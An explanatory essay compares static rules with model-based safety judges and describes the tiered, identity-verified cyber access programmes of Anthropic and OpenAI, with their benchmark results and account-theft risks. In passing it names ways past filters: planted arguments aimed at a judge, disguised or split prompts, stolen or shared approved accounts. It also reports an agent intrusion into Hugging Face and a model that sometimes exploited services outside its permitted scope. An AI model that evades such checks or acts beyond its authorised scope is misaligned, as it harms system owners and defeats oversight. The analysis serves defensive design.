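A rule can also decide many of these cases if it has the missing fact. A fraudulent payment looks like an honest one, but a policy engine that has the company's supplier register can compare the account numbers. Permissions can sometimes make it unnecessary to work out what the agent intended. In one of Yang's examples, a database query starts an outside program to send a whole table to an attacker. That attack fails if the agent's database account isn't allowed to start programs.

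Yang has shown that a good model copes much better than rules when nobody has foreseen the facts that make an action dangerous, though this is a narrower finding than a permanent boundary. On the 189 new actions, the four strongest results from model judges ranged from 75.7% to 85.2%, compared with 48.1% for the original rules. On another 630 actions, closer to those the rules were designed for, the rules were right 95.4% of the time and the best judge alone 91.0%. Letting a judge make the rules' verdict stricter, but not more lenient, raised accuracy to 98.3% and cut the share of missed dangers from 6.1% to 0.9%, without adding false alarms.

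Yang also reports that the full system never blocked a harmless action outright in 45,000 actions. That total came from replaying recorded verdicts, and the three test sets contain only 1,119 different actions between them. Suspending an action until a person reviews it doesn't count as a block, so harmless work could still have been delayed.

### Where static rules are hardest to replace

None of Yang's tests involved an attacker who adapted to the judge, for example by planting arguments in the text it reads. The wording of an invoice cannot change the result of a static rule that compares two account numbers.

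Because a static rule gives the same result every time, a company that has confirmed its support agents can't open the payroll table can rely on that result until somebody changes the rule or the roles. Testing a filter is less conclusive, because a filter that blocks one version of a harmful prompt may allow another.

For narrow questions, people can prove that a rule matches the policy behind it. Suppose a company has 6 roles, 40 tables and 3 operations (read, change and delete). That makes 6 × 40 × 3 = 720 possible requests, and an auditor can compare the system's answer to each one with the written policy. If the rule also depends on the hour, the country (say, one of 200) and whether the device belongs to the company, the number grows to 720 × 24 × 200 × 2, or about 6.9 million. That is too many for a person to read through, but software could check them all.

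Unlike static access rules, a content filter can't be checked on every possible input. With an alphabet of just 30 characters, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ possible prompts of 100 characters, and nobody has written down the right answer for most of them.

The proof covers the rule but not the truth of the facts it uses. All 720 answers can be correct while a thief with the payroll clerk's key reads the whole payroll. The ban on foreign nationals would easily have passed this kind of audit, since a user either is a foreign national or isn't. Static rules are more dependable when they use facts that the operator sets, such as which tools an agent has, than when they use facts about people, who can lose a key, lend it or lie about where they come from.

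## What happens when identity checks set the strength of the filters?

A filter that only reads the text can't treat a defender and an attacker differently if they send the same text. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step of a repair or a break-in.

Under tiered access, the provider checks in advance who a user is and what work they do. Approved users get weaker filters, more capable models or both. The provider uses a static rule to assign users to tiers, and the tier determines how strict the dynamic filter is.

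An invented example shows how much the filter's decision depends on identity checks. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a working exploit, of whom 50 are attackers and the rest are defenders. Blocking a defender does 1 unit of harm (C), and blocking an attacker prevents 99 units (H). Blocking is worthwhile when the chance of misuse, p, is greater than C / (C + H), which here is 1%. For an unknown user the chance is 5%, so the filter should block the request.

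Now suppose the provider checks all 1,000 people and approves 90% of the defenders and 2% of the attackers. That leaves 855 defenders and 1 attacker. The chance of misuse falls to about 0.12%, and the filter should let approved users have the exploit. But if the provider approves 20% of the attackers, 10 of them get access and the chance of misuse is about 1.2%, so the filter should block the exploit for approved users too.

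### From a list of partners to three tiers

Anthropic began by giving only selected organisations access to the unreleased Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026. The partners included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

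Limiting access to a list of 200 partners let Anthropic share the model before it had a filter precise enough for cybersecurity, but the list was far too short. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, the list covered one in a thousand of them.

The partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July in 33 survey reports, fewer than half of which gave the number repaired, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of patches so far at over 9,300. The release clearly helped defenders find flaws, but it is less clear how many they have fixed.

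Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program that gave vetted security teams weaker filters on its Opus and Sonnet models. Unverified users of Claude Opus 5 could still search source code for vulnerabilities, but SecurityWeek reports that the filters blocked them from writing exploits, searching compiled programs and doing penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

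On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers. All three tiers include its Mythos models, so the tier changes the strength of the filters, not the choice of model. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software |
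| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Login | Multi-factor authentication | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, company-domain accounts | The same, plus single sign-on |
| Devices and staff | No listed conditions | Devices under the organisation's control, limits on outgoing connections, background checks | The same, plus managed devices with malware protection |
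| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer | None |

### What applicants have to prove

An individual needs a physical passport or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of that work. An in-house red team, which tests its own employer's systems by attacking them, must document the employer's security programme, for example with a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show its skill through certificates, published research or a redacted report. A testing firm can qualify with a single strong credential,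 such as a recent credit in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without one must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers, advertise its testing services publicly and provide a recent report, contract or client reference.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have permission to test critical systems and list the tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow. Anthropic and the US government jointly review the applicants.

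Approval covers only the organisation's own systems by default. A firm that tests customers' systems needs a second approval, and its customers may not prompt the model themselves. Members must also normally let Anthropic keep records of their use.

In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. An attacker can easily avoid the last restriction by not stating the intent. Other limits don't depend on the user's honesty. Real-time filters block ransomware deployment and tests of high-risk safety systems even for users with Red Team Access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. The programme also leaves Anthropic's biology filters unchanged.

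### The conditions from 15 December 2026

Until 15 December, Defense Access requires organisations to use some form of multi-factor authentication and to replace their API keys at least every seven days. From that date, the login must resist phishing. A hardware key does so because it responds only to the genuine website, whereas a person can be tricked into typing a code from their phone into a fake one.

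Static and long-lived API keys also stop being acceptable. Anthropic's setup instructions go further. They already require API keys to be turned off in the two higher tiers, and they rule out all API keys for Defense Access after 15 December. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent key to steal.

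The change matters because a thief can take a lot in seven days. A key that expired after seven days would have stopped METR's intruder after one week instead of three, unless the intruder also got the replacement. But a week of use at the average rate was still worth about $200,000.

### Fifty attempts in each tier

Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark in which a model has to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted each of 10 challenges five times, for a total of 50 attempts in each setting. Help Net Security reports the results for three settings, and ETV Bharat adds the success rate without safeguards.

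| Setting | Attempts that the safeguards blocked | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 (68%) |
| No safeguards | Not applicable | 67.6% |

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 4 successes and 34, so Defense Access and Red Team Access really do differ on tasks like these. The difference between no approval and Defense Access is much less certain, since 0 and 4 out of 50 could come from similar underlying rates. Such a small difference isn't a fault in the tier, because the benchmark consists of attacks, which Defense Access mostly isn't meant to allow. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether verified defenders can now analyse malware without interruption.

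Every attempt that the Defense Access filters didn't block succeeded. If each new attempt independently had the same 8% chance of success, an attacker with Defense Access would have about a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, though the blocked attempts should draw attention to the account. The chance of success may also differ a lot between challenges. If all four successes came from one challenge, repeated attempts at the other nine might all fail.

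The close match between 68% and 67.6% is expected, because the Red Team filters blocked nothing and the model should succeed about as often as it does without them. (ETV Bharat gives 67.6% as the result for Specialized Access, but 50 attempts can only produce an even percentage, so it must come from a different set of runs.) On these challenges, the Red Team filters would have offered no protection against an attacker with access to the tier. Protection against such an attacker depends on the identity check, account security and monitoring afterwards.

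The results don't include a person trying to get past the filters. A plainly described attack is easier to block at the first prompt than a disguised attack, or one split between conversations, is to recognise. The attempts can't measure how often Anthropic approves the wrong applicant or how often thieves take over an approved account. The results cover Opus 5.5, but every tier also includes Mythos, which CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes as Anthropic's most cyber-capable family of models.

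### OpenAI's route to Daybreak

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Security teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. By May, according to True Tech's *OpenAI launches AI-powered Daybreak cyber defense platform*, the company offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5: the standard model, the same model with fewer restrictions for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks.

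In August OpenAI reorganised these levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue members get fewer refusals from some general-purpose models for defensive work. Red members also get models that OpenAI trained specifically to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, came out in November, and Red members need further approval to use it.

OpenAI's own tests show why it trained separate models. On a set of sensitive requests, such as those for chains of exploits or ways around a login, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Blue access removed filters around Sol, but the model's trained refusals remained and evidently stopped nearly all of these requests.

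Blue members get fewer refusals from only some models. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra unless the organisation has Red approval. A Blue member therefore has to choose between a newer model with full restrictions and an older one, such as GPT-6 Sol, with fewer. The standard safeguards probably explain a test of remote attacks reported in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), in which Astra with Blue access refused every task and GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%.

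OpenAI's account rules for individuals are stricter than Anthropic's. An individual with Blue access needs a paid plan and a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard. The secret that proves the owner's identity can't leave the key, so a passkey saved on a phone doesn't qualify. OpenAI also turns off passwords, text-message codes and ordinary email recovery for these accounts. It moved the deadline for existing users to comply from 1 September to 1 October.

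These rules make accounts hard to steal, but they also make it easy for owners to lose access. OpenAI makes anyone who uses a recovery key wait 48 hours, and a user who has lost every key may never get the account back. A user who turns off the extra security can lose Blue approval and has to verify their identity again, with no guarantee of being reapproved.

By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Someone who stole an API key would also have to send requests through one of those networks.

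An approved organisation can sometimes weaken the filters for only some of its staff. Anthropic lets administrators on its Enterprise and API plans assign access to particular roles or workspaces, but on its Team plan the weaker filters apply to every user. OpenAI also lets administrators choose who gets access, and it requires users of its newer models to switch Daybreak on for a request. An employee using one of those models for a spreadsheet can therefore leave the stronger filters in place. But a thief who has taken over the account can switch Daybreak on too.

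The main difference is that Anthropic gives all its tiers the same models and varies the filters, while OpenAI varies both. Anthropic's design lets a verified defender use its most capable model for defensive work without being allowed to use it for attacks, but it relies on the filters to separate the two. OpenAI can withhold a specialised model from Blue members altogether, which is simpler to enforce but also denies them the model's defensive abilities.

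### Researchers without an employer

Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, Specialized Access or Daybreak Red. Independent researchers who work for bug bounties can get Defense Access, but exploit development requires the tier above. This is a problem for them if a company wants a working demonstration of a flaw before it pays.

A reasonable security argument for the restriction is that an organisation can carry out background checks, control devices and remove an employee's access, while an individual has nobody to do this. Small firms can also qualify for Red Team Access, but the requirement for two certified testers and a year of registration excludes a skilled person who works alone.

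Anthropic has partly answered this objection by giving people results from Mythos without letting them prompt it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to a model carries the most risk. Anthropic's Claude Security product scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer can't ask Mythos for an exploit. This is more useful to people who maintain software than to researchers whose job is to attack it. At the time of the announcement, the product was available only to customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan.

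Some researchers also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails, according to TechCrunch reporting in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The 2.0% completion rate supports this complaint for work that resembles an attack. The companies would have a stronger case for keeping individuals out of the higher tiers if they had shown that hardware keys, identity checks and a record of reported vulnerabilities weren't enough. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access as an exception, but nobody can apply for one.

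### Waiting for approval

A company under attack may need help within hours. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, responders couldn't use frontier models, according to Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. He thinks Daybreak Blue solves this problem, but it can do so only for organisations that already have approval, since even Anthropic's two-day approval target is too slow during an attack.

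Security teams can apply before they need access, and Anthropic gives qualifying applicants lower-tier access while it reviews their application for the higher tier. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. In an earlier description of the programme, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. A large company can spare someone to collect certificates and resubmit the form, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software may give up.

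### Who decides who is a defender

Tiered access lets private companies decide whose security work deserves help. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an applicant fails the identity check at OpenAI, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the result or explain the checks behind it.

Someone has to make these decisions unless everyone gets the same filter. Anthropic's published list of acceptable evidence helps, because applicants know what to prepare and outsiders can criticise the criteria. But meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval, so a rejected applicant can't use the list to show that Anthropic was wrong.

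The US government's role in Specialized Access raises a further problem because the government has its own interests, though it may also know about threats that a company can't investigate. A European electricity company that wants to test its own grid would have to pass a review in which American officials take part. The June dispute over a South Korean telecoms firm's access to Mythos showed that Anthropic and US officials can disagree about who is trustworthy. An independent appeal would give foreign applicants more protection than a second review by the same people.

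### Approved accounts as targets

A stolen Red Team account is far more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. Anthropic's benchmark recorded 34 successes with Red Team access and none with ordinary access. Resellers of stolen keys would presumably charge more for such an account, and criminals have reason to spend longer stealing one.

The limits on approved users reduce this risk. Suppose each user's account independently has a 1% chance of compromise in a year. With 75 users, the chance that at least one account falls is 1 − 0.99⁷⁵, or about 53%. With 25 users, it is 22%. If stronger logins cut each user's risk to 0.1%, the chance for 75 users falls to about 7%. (The annual rates are invented.)

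Phishing-resistant logins and approved networks block the most common ways of using a stolen credential from elsewhere. They do much less if the attacker controls an approved employee's computer, because the requests then come from that employee's device on an approved network. They also don't stop an approved person from sharing access, as reportedly happened when a contractor's friends used Mythos Preview.

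The identity check can fail too. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. It doesn't say whether anyone had misused the accounts.

A genuine login by an approved tester doesn't establish that the target's owner has agreed to the test. OpenAI added monitoring to GPT-6 Cyber for actions outside the user's authorisation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). In one test, the model avoided exploiting a service outside its permitted scope in 99.93% of runs without special instructions. The test measures whether the model stays within the scope it is given, but a dishonest user can give it a false scope. A policy engine could add a further check by refusing connections to any address not on a signed list supplied by the system's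 owner.
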